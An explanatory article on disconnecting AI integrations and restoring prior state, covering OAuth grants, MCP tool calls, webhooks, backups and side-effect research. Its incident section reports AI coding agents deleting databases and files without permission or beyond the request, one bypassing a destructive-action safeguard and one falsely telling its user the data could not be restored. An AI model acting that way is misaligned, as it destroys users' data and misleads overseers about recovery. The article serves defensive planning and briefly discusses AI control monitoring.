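# Reversible AI integrations: how to disconnect them cleanly and restore the earlier state

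## What an AI integration is and what reversing it means

An AI integration is a lasting link through which an AI system reads from or acts on another service, such as a mailbox, calendar, file store or customer database. Reversing the integration means ending its access, stopping the work it has started, deleting the copies it made and restoring what it changed. People use "disconnect" for all of this, which causes confusion because the Disconnect button in a typical assistant ends the access and leaves most of the rest undone.

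The AI system in an integration is usually an agent, which carries out a task by calling tools over several steps. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (a standards body for digital identity), distinguishes agents from ordinary software in that a model chooses the actions while the task is running. A programmer can read conventional code and work out which records it could change. An agent's changes depend on what the user typed and what the model found along the way, so anyone who wants to undo them later needs a record of what the agent did.

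In an invented example, a company of 40 people connects an assistant to its mail, calendar, files and customer database. Over the next 90 days, the assistant indexes 12,000 files, building a searchable copy of their contents. It sets up 6 webhooks (standing instructions to a service to send data to an address when something happens) and 3 scheduled jobs. It also alters 400 customer records and sends 25 emails to customers. The company then wants to remove the assistant and put everything back as it was.

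### Consent, grants and tokens

The crudest way to connect an application to an account is to give it the password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) lists several problems with this, including that the application has to store the password and gets far more access than it needs. The worse problem for reversibility is that the owner cannot revoke one application's access without changing the password, which cuts off all the others too. OAuth, the standard behind most assistant connections, solves this by giving each application its own credentials.

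Under OAuth, the assistant never receives the employee's password. When an employee clicks Connect, the assistant's software sends the employee's browser to an authorization server, which issues credentials for the service. The employee signs in there and sees a consent screen listing the requested permissions. If the employee agrees, the authorization server records a grant, which is the permission by which a user or administrator lets an application use an account. The server then sends the browser back with a temporary code, which the assistant's software exchanges for an access token. The software includes that token with every later request, and the service checks it before responding.

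Access tokens are usually short-lived, to limit the damage if one leaks. The authorization server may therefore also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the assistant can exchange for a new access token when the old one expires. With a refresh token, an integration can still be working 90 days after someone approved it, even if nobody has signed in since.

Each access token has a scope, which limits what the token's holder may do, such as reading files without changing them. OAuth defines no scopes, so each service defines its own. Users may have little control over which scopes they grant. For Google apps in ChatGPT, the user must approve every permission requested for the selected apps and can narrow the access only by selecting fewer apps, according to OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*.

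A company will usually have many grants. According to OpenAI, most ChatGPT apps require each user to sign in separately after an administrator turns the app on. An administrator can also consent for a whole organization at once, as in the Microsoft approval step described in OpenAI's *SharePoint app and setup in ChatGPT*. OAuth also lets an application use its own credentials, by prior arrangement and with no user involved. The invented company could easily have 40 personal grants for mail and calendar, an organization-wide grant for files and an application credential for the customer database, and an employee who clicks Disconnect would withdraw only one of those 42 permissions.

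### One request, from instruction to changed record

A token gives the assistant permission to reach the database, and the model then acts on it through tool calls. A tool call is one request from an agent to outside software to read or change something. These calls usually use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The US NSA's security guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), describes it as the de facto standard, and the July release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026) puts downloads of its main software libraries at close to half a billion a month.

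Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes how MCP divides the work among three pieces of software. The host is the assistant application, which keeps the conversation and handles the user's consent. The host runs clients, and each client communicates with exactly one server. The server offers the tools for a particular service.

Suppose that a salesperson at the invented company asks the assistant to update a customer's billing address from an email that arrived yesterday. The request goes roughly like this:

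1. The client asks the database's MCP server for its tools. The server returns a list, with a name, a description and the expected inputs for each tool.
2. The host passes the instruction and the tool descriptions to the model. The model selects a mail tool to read the email, then a tool for updating customers, and fills in the customer number and the new address.
3. The host may ask the salesperson to confirm. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, but this is a recommendation, and the protocol prescribes no particular interface.
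4. The client sends the tool call, with the access token attached.
5. The MCP server checks that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for this MCP server. It then makes its own request to the database, often with a different credential. South reported in 2025 that MCP had not fully standardized this last leg, and that it often relied on custom code.
6. The database overwrites the old address. The server returns a result, and the assistant reports that the job is done.

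The exchange might take a few seconds. Afterwards the conversation contains text from the email, and there may also be copies in logs. Anthropic, for example, logs the parameters and responses of tool calls. But the old address may not be saved anywhere. An MCP result can hold text, structured data and an error flag, but it has no dedicated field for the value that a call replaced. Unless the tool's developer added such a field, the database keeps a history, or somebody saved a copy beforehand, undoing this edit means finding the old address some other way, and the invented company has 400 such edits.

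What the salesperson agreed to in step 3 also matters. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes a grant, which delegates authority to an agent, from an approval, which confirms a sensitive operation or expands the grant. Withdrawing the grant on day 90 does not undo an edit that somebody approved on day 12.

Access through MCP is harder to pin down than the six steps suggest. Since the July 2026 version, the protocol has treated each request independently, so there is no session to end, and anyone with a valid token can send another request. The scopes granted can also widen over time. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a server that receives a request beyond the token's scope should refuse it and name the scope required. A client acting for a user should then seek a new token that covers both the old scopes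 and the new one. By day 90, the assistant may have much more access than the first consent screen listed.

Authorization is optional in MCP. A server that runs as a local program typically takes its credentials from the settings of the machine it runs on, and it may not appear in an account's list of connected apps. Agents that operate a web browser are even harder to manage because, as South points out, they bypass the controls built around programming interfaces. If such an agent works inside a user's signed-in browser, there may be no separate grant to withdraw, and its access lasts as long as the user stays signed in.

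### Webhooks and background jobs

In the address example a person started the work. Much of what an integration does has no such trigger.

With a webhook, the service starts the exchange. For example, a customer database might send details to the assistant's address whenever someone adds a customer. The assistant doesn't need an access token to receive these details, so an expired token doesn't by itself stop them from arriving. Somebody has to delete the webhook, unless the service removes it along with the grant.

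Background jobs run without a new instruction from the user. Some run on a schedule. For example, one of the invented company's three jobs reads the overnight email at six each morning and updates the customer database from it. Others wait in a queue for a service to process them, or take a long time to finish. MCP has an extension for long-running work, called Tasks, that lets the client check a job's status later.

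Indexing is also a background job, and it greatly affects what an integration leaves behind. Mistral AI's *How can I control or delete data connected to third-party tools?* says that the company's email and calendar connectors read data when the user asks and need no lasting copy, so there is no index to delete. Its connectors for cloud drives and document repositories may index whole libraries in advance. The same service can be connected with or without an index. OpenAI notes that an ordinary connection from ChatGPT to a Google account does not automatically create a personal index, but an administrator can separately set up indexing of the company's Google Drive.

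A channel is any route by which the integration can receive data or cause a change. Credentials, webhooks, queued jobs and any sub-agents the assistant has passed work to are all channels. Closing the one on the settings page does not necessarily close the others.

### Four meanings of "disconnected"

"We disconnected it" can mean any of four things. At the invented company they would look like this:

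| Result | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Work has stopped | No tool call is running or waiting, and none of the 3 scheduled jobs will start |
| Access has ended | Every service refuses the integration's credentials, and the 6 webhooks send nothing |
| Copies are gone | The index of 12,000 files no longer exists, and neither do the copies in chats, saved memories and logs |
| The prior state is back | The 400 customer records, and any settings or permissions the assistant changed, are as they were before it changed them |

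The 25 emails don't fit in the table. They are in the customers' mailboxes, and withdrawing the assistant's access does not bring them back. The company can send a correction, but that is a new action that offsets the emails without erasing them.

Any of the four results can hold while the other three fail. Take stopped work. On a Friday evening an administrator pauses the three scheduled jobs, nothing is waiting in a queue, and nobody uses the assistant over the weekend. All work has stopped. But the tokens are still good, the index is intact and the 400 records are still altered. On Monday anyone can set the assistant going again by typing a sentence. (Some switches don't achieve even this much. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* warns that turning off suggested prompts, which draw on connected apps, neither disconnects the apps nor stops existing scheduled tasks.)

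Most Disconnect buttons only end access. Disconnecting an account in ChatGPT stops future access through that account but leaves existing chats, saved files and memories in place. Google's *Learn about linked apps* warns that after a user deletes the link, the app may keep the data it already has. Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking an agent's credential also does not cancel a request the agent has already submitted. For example, if an assistant has scheduled a message with a mail service for nine o'clock and the company revokes the assistant's access at half past eight, the message may still go out.

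Now suppose that an administrator deletes only the index, the chats, the memories and the logs. The invented company's assistant still has its grants, so the next scheduled job can fetch the same material again. Similarly, deleting a conversation or a saved memory in ChatGPT does not disconnect the app it came from. Some products do link copies and access. When an administrator disconnects one of Mistral's indexing connectors, users in the organization lose access and Mistral schedules the indexed data for deletion, so the copy still exists for some time after access ends.

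The company can also restore the earlier state without disconnecting the assistant, though the restored state may not last. One afternoon it restores all 400 customer records from a copy it saved before connecting the assistant. Every record is now correct, but nobody has revoked the grants or cancelled the jobs. At six the next morning, the scheduled job reads the overnight mail and starts changing customer records again.

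## Why undoing is a safety requirement

An agent with write access to a customer database will sometimes change the wrong record. A company can try to prevent such errors or catch them before they take effect, but some will get through. The harm then depends on whether anybody can restore the record. This is the argument for making reversibility a safety requirement alongside accuracy and monitoring.

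Prevention has improved, but not steadily. OpenAI tests whether its models can finish a coding task without overwriting a user's changes placed in their way. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that the flagship model, Sol, scored slightly below its predecessor at avoiding overwrites. In separate coding tests, GPT-5.6 also went beyond the user's intent more often than the older model, though still rarely. OpenAI describes a later model, GPT-6 Astra, as significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions. Because the error rate can rise between versions, a company whose assistant switches models automatically can't rely on a rate it measured on an earlier model.

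Catching errors in time is hard because agents are fast. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that a developer wrote on Reddit in September 2026 that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The developer later removed the post, so the figures rest on one person's account. If they are right, someone who stopped the agent after ten seconds would already have lost more than 4,600 files.

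*What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, an essay by the blogger miclchen, describes the typical oversight of a workplace agent as an occasional glance at its log. The essay presents reversibility as a complement to AI control, a line of safety research that tests how well a monitor catches an agent assumed to be hostile. If a company can undo the damage, the monitor doesn't have to be perfect. Undoing works much better for changes than for disclosures. Deleting a message doesn't make the colleagues who read it forget it, and restoring a database doesn't retrieve a copy that somebody took with a stolen credential.

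### The expected loss, with and without undo

A short formula shows how much undo is worth. Let *p* be the chance that an action is an error and *L* the loss if the error stands. Without undo, the expected loss per action is:

*pL*

Now suppose that the company can try to reverse errors. Let *q* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, *c* the cost of a successful undo, and *k* the upkeep per action, such as storage for old versions. The expected loss becomes:

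*p*[(1 − *q*)*L* + *qc*] + *k*

When an error occurs, the company pays only *c* if the undo works and suffers the full loss if it fails. It pays *k* for every action, even when no error occurs.

In an invented example, a bulk edit to a customer database has *p* = 0.01, *L* = $50,000, *q* = 0.9, *c* = $500 and *k* = $2. Without undo, the expected loss is $500. With undo, failed undos contribute 0.1 × $50,000 = $5,000 and successful ones 0.9 × $500 = $450. Multiplying the $5,450 total by 0.01 gives $54.50, and adding the $2 upkeep brings it to $56.50.

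Almost all of that remaining loss comes from the undos that fail, so the result is very sensitive to *q*:

| Chance that an undo succeeds | Expected loss per action |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | $11.95 |
| 0.9 | $56.50 |
| 0.5 | $254.50 |
| 0 | $502.00 |

The last row shows a company that pays for backups and has never noticed that they don't work. It is $2 worse off than a company with no backups, and it is probably more careless.

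Subtracting the second formula from the first gives the saving per action, *pq*(*L* − *c*) − *k*. With the figures above, the saving is positive only when the possible loss exceeds about $722, so undo is not worth building for every trivial action.

The formula also leaves out the risk of losing everything at once, because it gives only an average. Hundreds of actions often depend on one backup. If each of 400 wrong edits has an independent 90% chance of recovery, the company will get back about 360 of the old values. If all 400 depend on one backup with a 90% chance of working, the average is still 360, but the company has a one-in-ten chance of getting none of them back.

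### Does undo just invite more delegation?

People will probably give an agent more to do if they know they can reverse its work. The essay by miclchen counts this as a benefit: someone who would never let an agent send email might agree if the emails waited as drafts for approval. But the extra delegation could cancel the safety gain. If the company in the example responds to its new undo system by delegating ten times as many actions, its total expected loss is $565, more than the original $500. The loss reaches $500 again at a little under nine times as many actions.

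The usual reply is that the extra work has value. The company gets nine more actions for $65 of additional expected loss, or about $7 each. Without undo, the same ten actions would have carried an expected loss of $5,000. If each action saves an employee half an hour, the time saved is worth more than the added loss.

But the trade is good for the company, and the losses may fall on its customers. Delegation may also change the other numbers. If people check less carefully because they trust the undo button, and *p* doubles to 0.02, the expected loss rises to $111 per action and $1,110 for ten. The objection is therefore valid against anyone who treats reversibility as enough reason to widen an agent's access. A company needs a separate limit on how much the agent may do, but it doesn't follow that the company would be safer without undo.

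### Deletions, and what came back

The 0.9 in the example is made up. Published incidents can't supply a real figure, since people post about disasters and not about uneventful restores, but they do suggest that recovery mostly depends on having a copy the deletion didn't touch and somebody who knows the copy exists.

In July 2025, an AI agent made by Replit deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the entrepreneur community SaaStr, without his permission. The agent told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* quotes a Replit spokesperson who said that the agent had "hallucinated" this and that saved checkpoints eventually reversed the deletion. Replit now makes the agent search the company's documentation before answering such questions. A working undo system is of little use to someone who believes it doesn't exist, and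 an agent that has just made a serious error is not a reliable source on whether the error can be repaired.

In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its database in nine seconds. It was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the agent encountered a credential mismatch during a routine task and deleted a storage volume to fix it, despite a safeguard against destructive actions without explicit permission. The founder, Jer Crane, said that three months of reservations and new customer signups were gone. The outage lasted 30 hours, and the company recovered its data two days later.

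Accounts of this case conflict on which credential the agent used and how the backups were lost, both of which matter for recovery. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent found an AWS key (a credential for Amazon's cloud) in the code, used it to delete the database and deleted the backups as well. Crane wrote on X that the agent used a token for Railway, the firm hosting the database, and that a single command deleted both the data and the backups because they were stored in the same volume. A usable copy must have survived, because the data was restored. Crane blamed Cursor and the model, while much of the online reaction blamed Crane, according to Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*.

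Several users lost files in July 2026, soon after the release of GPT-5.6. The Chinese report *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* (鹭羽, 2026) describes two cases with very different outcomes. Matt Shumer, an AI company founder, lost nearly every file on a Mac and could not recover them. Bruno Lemos, a developer, had asked for a small set of test data. The agent created it, ran its tests, then started a clean-up that nobody had requested and deleted Lemos's production database. The agent couldn't restore the database automatically, but Lemos had made a manual backup an hour before. Both people were using the same model, and the difference in outcome seems to have been mostly luck.

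In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said that the deletions happened most often when users gave the coding tool full access and ran it without a sandbox, which would have confined it to part of the machine. He said the model tried to redefine $HOME, the setting that holds the location of a user's personal folder, to point to a temporary directory, and then deleted the real folder by mistake. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI called such cases extremely rare and promised extra safeguards. Those safeguards should reduce *p*, but they can't restore folders that have already been deleted.

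Recovery can also be partial. Later that month a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to the live database of a personal website. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reconstructs the incident from the developer's Reddit post. The agent ran a command that needs a scratch database, but supplied the address of the live one. The database tool empties its scratch database before use, so it wiped all 22 tables, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. It then began to rebuild the structure from outdated files, which had no record of two of the tables, so those two vanished altogether. The developer recovered much of the content from backups and other sources but still had to rebuild and refill parts of the site. Someone who checked only that the database was running again would not have noticed that two tables were missing.

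The best-known case of autumn 2026, the deletion of a finished reality series, may have been a human mistake rather than the work of an AI agent. On October 14, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that an agent had deleted the finished edit of *The Challenge Sverige* from its production company's server. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) was among the articles that repeated the claim. *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (Euronews, 2026), citing Aftonbladet, put the lost work at hundreds of days. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, then investigated and found that a person had deleted the series by mistake and that the backup had failed. The raw footage survived, so the producers can edit the series again, but the premiere has moved from November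 to 2027.

TV4's account is the better supported of the two because it comes from a named executive after an investigation, though a broadcaster has reasons to prefer a dull explanation. For reversibility, the cause hardly matters. The producers had a backup system, but on the day they needed it, *q* for the edit was zero. They could still recreate the work, but doing so would take months.

### When restoring does harm

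Even a successful restore can bring back a known flaw. Suppose the invented company from the previous section saved a complete copy of its systems before connecting the assistant. On day 40 it removed a former employee's access to a shared folder, and on day 60 it fixed a security hole in the customer database. If it restores the whole copy on day 90, it recovers its 400 customer records, but it also restores the former employee's access and reopens the security hole.

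The remedy is to put back only the records that the assistant changed, or to restore everything in isolation and reapply the later security fixes before reconnecting it. Either approach requires more checking and makes each undo more expensive. In the worked example, however, raising the cost of an undo from $500 to $5,000 raises the expected loss per action to only $97, still far below $500.

Rolling back only part of a system can also leave it inconsistent. SE-ML's *Rollback & Reversibility*, a guide to working with coding agents, gives the example of an agent that renames a function, then updates the 12 places that use it, the tests, and the documentation. Reversing only some of those steps leaves code that refers to a name that no longer exists. The guide recommends saving a checkpoint after each verified unit of work, so there is always a consistent state to return to.

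Restoring can also erase evidence. Writing the old customer records over the new ones destroys the altered values, and a rollback of the whole server may take the logs with it. The company could then no longer tell whether the assistant had misunderstood an instruction or had followed one hidden in a malicious email, and it might reconnect the assistant with the same weakness. The company can avoid this by copying the altered data and the logs somewhere the rollback can't reach before restoring. But a company in the middle of a 30-hour outage, with customers unable to find their bookings, will be tempted to skip the copying, so it needs to set this up beforehand.

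### Reversibility in planning and AI safety research

Researchers were studying how to undo actions long before chatbots were connected to mailboxes. In classical planning, a program uses an exact description of what each action does to find a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. *Undoing the Effects of Action Sequences* (2008), by Thomas Eiter, Esra Erdem and Wolfgang Faber, examines when further actions can restore the earlier state. Whether an action is reversible depends on what else the system can do. For example, deleting a file is reversible if the system has a trash folder and a command to restore from it. A classical planner also has a complete description of the earlier state, which the invented company lacks.

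AI safety researchers came to the subject by studying side effects. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues pointed out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) that an agent rewarded for one thing may be indifferent to everything else. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room has no reason to avoid knocking over a vase on the way. One remedy is to penalize the agent for its impact on its surroundings.

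It is harder than it sounds to define that penalty. An obvious choice is to penalize the agent when it can no longer return to its starting state. But this penalty reaches its maximum after the first irreversible act. Once the robot has broken one vase, it can break the rest for free. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability to deal with this. It looks at every possible state *s* and measures how much harder that state has become to reach:

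(1/*N*) Σₛ max(*R*(*b*, *s*) − *R*(*x*, *s*), 0)

Here *x* is the current state, *b* is the baseline, *N* is the number of states, and *R*(*x*, *s*) measures from 0 to 1 how easily the agent can get from *x* to *s*. Breaking a second vase puts more states out of reach, which increases the penalty further.

The choice of baseline also matters, and research on it applies directly to rollback. Suppose an agent's task is to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, and the baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted. The vase breaks in that baseline, so the agent can collect its reward for the rescue and then reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step. A company that restores all 400 records to their state on day 0 makes much the same mistake as the agent, because it also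 undoes the assistant's edits that were correct and that somebody wanted.

Attainable utility preservation, from Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli, replaces states with goals. It gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalizes an action *a* according to how much it changes the agent's ability to achieve them:

Σᵢ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|

*Qᵢ* is the value the agent could expect to achieve on goal *i*, and ∅ means doing nothing. In small simulated worlds, the method avoided damaging side effects even when the researchers chose the auxiliary goals at random.

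These methods all try to make the agent itself prefer reversible actions. Their formulas don't transfer directly to an office assistant, because nobody can list every possible state of a company's mail and files. miclchen favours changing the agent's surroundings instead, so that it can't take an irreversible action without asking. The practical advantage is that this doesn't depend on what the model has learned to prefer.

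### What official rules ask for

Official documents are clearer about stopping AI systems than about restoring what they changed. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls for mechanisms, with assigned responsibilities, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. It also calls for organizations to document and follow processes for recovering from incidents and errors. Recovery could equally mean restoring the prior state or getting the service running again, and the framework sets no test for either.

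Article 14 of the EU AI Act goes a little further for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as many used in hiring or credit scoring. Once these duties apply, providers will have to design such systems so that the people overseeing them can halt them "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure, and can disregard, override or reverse their output. The meaning of "reverse" is plain for a rejected job application, but if an agent has changed 400 records across three services, it is less clear that the word obliges anyone to have kept the old values. A system can also halt safely with all its errors in place, so a safe state is not necessarily the earlier one. An ordinary assistant for mail and calendars will often fall outside the high-risk class.

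Guidance written specifically for agents puts more emphasis on undoing. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026 and also voluntary, lists the reversibility of an agent's actions as a factor in judging its risk. It recommends human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. This helps a company decide what to let an agent do, but approving actions beforehand doesn't establish how to restore the earlier state when somebody approves one by mistake.

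## Listing the channels and recording the starting state

Before connecting an integration, a company should list the integration's channels and copy the current data, settings and permissions. It needs both the list and the copy to reverse the integration.

### The channel list

For each channel, the company should write down who owns it, where to see it, how to close it and what would prove that it is closed. The owner should be a particular employee, because nobody tends to take responsibility for a channel assigned to a whole department such as IT. A refused request is much stronger evidence that a channel is closed than an entry disappearing from a settings page.

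Suppose that the invented 40-person company keeps its mail, calendar and files in Google Workspace, and that two employees also let the assistant operate their browsers. Its list might look like this:

| Channel | Owner | Where to see it | How to close it | Proof that it is closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 personal grants for mail and calendar | IT manager | Google admin console, list of accessed apps | Revoke the grants and block the app | Google refuses a test request for each account |
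| 1 organization-wide grant for files, used by a service account | IT manager | Admin console, domain-wide delegation page | Remove the delegation and delete the account's keys | Google refuses a request for a test file |
| 1 API key for the customer database | Sales operations manager | Database's developer settings | Delete the key | The database rejects the old key |
| 2 signed-in browsers | The two employees | Each account's list of devices | Sign out every session | The old session no longer opens the account |
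| 6 webhooks | Sales operations manager | Database's webhook settings | Delete each one | Adding a test customer sends nothing |
| 3 scheduled jobs | The employee who created each job | Assistant's schedule page | Delete each job | The next start time passes and the log shows no run |
| Sub-agents and outside AI services | Purchasing manager | Supplier's documentation and task logs | Have the supplier cancel their tasks and credentials | Written confirmation, and no new requests in the services' logs |
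| File-sharing permissions | IT manager | Sharing settings | Remove any access the assistant added | No unexplained difference from the starting list |
| Mail rules and forwarding | Each employee | Mail settings | Remove any rule the assistant added | A test email reaches only the intended inbox |

An API key is a fixed credential that a program sends with its requests. A service account belongs to software instead of a person, and domain-wide delegation lets the account act for users across the organization without asking each of them. Google puts the settings for this delegation on a separate page from ordinary app access, so an administrator who checks only the list of apps could miss it.

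The last two rows are on the list because settings the assistant changed can remain after it is disconnected. If it created a rule that forwards invoices to an outside address, the mail service will keep forwarding them after every credential has stopped working. Which settings are at risk depends on how the assistant connects. According to *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* (Smith, 2026), Google's public MCP server for Gmail can't change filters, and the one for Drive can't share or move files. An agent in a signed-in browser doesn't have these limits.

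For each grant, the company should also record the app's client ID, the identifier that the authorization server uses for it, because app names are unreliable. *The Access You Forgot You Granted* (2026), by the security firm Material Security, describes an app called "gamma.com.ai" that employees at several of the firm's customers had connected. The employees apparently mistook it for Gamma, a well-known presentation tool, but a different developer had registered it.

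It also matters who clicked Allow. The security blog ad-cloud-sec explains that in Microsoft 365, when an app acts for a signed-in user, its access is an intersection:

effective access = (permissions the app received) ∩ (privileges of the user)

The same consent screen may give an integration access to one mailbox if an ordinary employee approves it, or to data across the company if an IT administrator does. A list that records only the permissions would show identical entries for both grants.

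Browser sessions are easy to forget because nobody sets them up deliberately. After a user signs in, the website leaves a session token in the browser so that the user doesn't have to sign in on every page, and anyone who copies the token may be able to use the account. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* examined tokens that malware had stolen from 5,871 machines. When the collection appeared on Telegram on August 2, 2026, 164 of the 561 tokens for Anthropic accounts and 9,213 of the 9,829 for Google accounts had not expired. Some of these may already have stopped working, because a provider can cancel a token before it expires. OECD's *Infostealer Malware Hijacks Anthropic Claude AI Sessions, Causing Financial Harm* (2026) records a case in which attackers used stolen sessions to get past Claude's login and run up charges.

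The row on sub-agents and outside AI services will be the hardest to fill in, because the company can't see them from its own settings. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* reviewed all 487 connectors (ready-made links to other services) in Claude's directory and found that 189 appeared to call a second AI service. PromptArmor sells monitoring for such links, and its count may be wrong. Still, a customer that has vetted only Claude may be sending data to a company it has never heard of. South adds that there is no clear mechanism for narrowing permissions at each step when agents pass work to sub-agents. The purchasing manager should ask the supplier to name any sub-agents and outside AI services before signing.

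### Dormant and invisible grants

The list of channels should include old grants, since an earlier trial of the same assistant may have left some behind. Material Security examined 22,332 apps connected to 21 customers' Workspace environments and found that 47.2% had gone unused for 90 days but still had access. More worryingly, 1,064 apps had no current users but still held a former user's credential. Clockwise, an AI calendar assistant, had closed after Salesforce acquired it, but several customers still had active grants that let it read and change mail and calendars.

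These figures come from a vendor's own customers, in a report that recommends the vendor's product. Some details also don't quite match. The report dates the arrival of 91% of AI apps to a 16-month window starting in January 2024, but it was published in June 2026, almost 30 months after that window opened. Material Security's *The OAuth & Google Workspace Risk Report* gives 20 environments instead of 21, and gives a percentage as a share of grants that the other report gives as a share of apps. The Clockwise example is good evidence that grants can remain after a service ends, but the 47.2% shouldn't be treated as an estimate for companies in general.

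An abandoned app can also get a new owner. Help Net Security's *OAuth marketplace apps keep access after publishers vanish* describes an audit that found 89 apps whose publishers' web domains were for sale. A buyer could receive the publisher's account-recovery emails and take over the app, possibly along with the access its users had granted.

Google's instructions for Workspace administrators describe a list of every app that has accessed the organization's data, with its client ID, permissions and number of users. Administrators can block any third-party app on the list. A September 2026 report claimed that administrators cannot see some grants, but this is wrong as a general claim about company accounts. Details typically take 24 to 48 hours to appear, so a recent grant may be missing. By default, employees can connect any third-party app that requests only unrestricted data, so new apps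 can appear without IT approval.

The company's Google console may not fully record a connection that involves a personal account. Bold Security's *Account Confusion Risk in Claude Connectors* describes how connectors can mix up personal and company accounts, so that company data ends up in personal ones. If an employee links the company's Claude account to a personal Gmail account, the grant belongs to the personal account and the company's console has no record of it. If an employee links a personal Claude account to the company's Drive, the console lists Claude, but Google's instructions don't mention a field showing which Claude account received access. The administrator can revoke the app's access but may not be able to find out where the files went.

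So somebody also has to check the assistant's side. For Claude, PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications* points to the Connectors page under organization settings, where an administrator can enable or delete each connector. That page doesn't cover employees' personal accounts, so the company has to ask about those.

### Saving the starting state

The copy of the starting state should cover at least the following:

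- mail rules, forwarding addresses and calendar-sharing settings for each account
- the people and links that have access to each file, and whether they can edit it
- the customer records, with every field the assistant will be able to change
- the webhooks, keys and scheduled jobs that already exist, so that new ones stand out
- the tools that each MCP server offers, with their descriptions

The last item is easy to get, since any MCP client can request it. Each export needs a date. The company should also keep the copy where the assistant has no write access, to avoid a repeat of the PocketOS deletion.

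There are two ways to save data. The company can copy everything at the start, or save the old value each time the assistant changes something. If there are *N* records of average size *s*, then *k* full copies take up:

*kNs*

Saving the old value at each of *n* changes takes up:

*n*(*s* + *m*)

Here *m* is the size of a note recording the time, the new value and the tool call that made the change. Suppose the company's database has 20,000 customer records of 5 KB each, and each note takes 1 KB. A full copy takes 100 MB. Saving the old values and notes for 400 edits takes 2.4 MB, and this method takes less space than a full copy until the assistant has made about 16,700 edits.

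For a database this size, the difference hardly matters. The files and mail are larger, at 24 GB for 12,000 files of 2 MB each and 200 GB for 40 mailboxes of 5 GB each. Storing a copy of everything would still cost only about $4.50 a month, assuming a price of two cents per gigabyte per month.

The choice will therefore usually depend less on cost than on whether the company can intercept every change and whether people are editing the same data. A full copy preserves the old value even if the assistant changed it through a browser or a tool that keeps no record. It is also safer before a bulk edit or a change to the database's structure, such as removing a field. However, it can't separate the assistant's changes from everyone else's. If employees edit 3,000 other records during the 90 days, a comparison with the day-0 copy will show 3,400 changed records but not which 400 the assistant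 changed.

Saving each old value solves that problem, but only for changes made through software that does this. The invented company should do both for its customer database, since together they take up barely 100 MB. It should also export all its settings and permission lists, which are small. A second copy of 40 mailboxes is harder to justify, because somebody then has to protect another 200 GB of private correspondence. For email, it makes more sense to log which messages the assistant moves or deletes. For files, the company may be able to rely on the service's version history, if it keeps versions long enough.

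A company that has already connected its assistant should still make these exports, but label them with the export date, because the assistant may already have altered the state they record. Audit logs and version histories may go back further and are worth exporting soon, since many services delete them after a set period.

### How the list goes out of date

PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked 2,517 connectors from mid-May to the end of June 2026 and found that 931 of them, or 37%, had changed. It counted changes of any kind, including a reworded tool description, but a July 2026 headline based on this figure, on Antipov's report, said that a third of Claude and ChatGPT connectors had changed their permissions within six weeks.

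Changes to permissions in the strict sense were much rarer. Connectors requested 86 new OAuth scopes in total, so at most 86 connectors (3.4%) gained any. The real number is probably lower, because Slack's connector went from 1 scope to 34 and Brex's added 16.

A connector can become more powerful without requesting new permissions. If a user has already approved a broad scope, the developer can add a tool that makes fuller use of it. During the study, developers added 1,686 tools to existing connectors, and 21 connectors that could previously only read data gained tools for creating, editing or deleting it. Dropbox's connector grew from 8 tools, none of which could delete or overwrite data, to 24, including 4 that could. In August, TechRadar's *'I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply'* reported that Claude could now send emails through Gmail as well as draft them. If a company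 had listed its mail connector as unable to send anything, its list would have been incorrect after that change.

If connectors change independently at the rate PromptArmor found, a company with four of them has an 84% chance that at least one will change within six weeks (1 − 0.63⁴). This is only a rough guide, because some suppliers change theirs far more often than others, but an annual review is clearly too infrequent. The company could save each server's tool list every week and have a script report the differences, so that a person has to read only the changes. The channel list also needs updating when an employee leaves or changes jobs, and whenever somebody connects a new app. 1Password's *Block third-party apps in Google Workspace* points out that a user can grant access again after it is revoked, so the table calls for blocking the app too.

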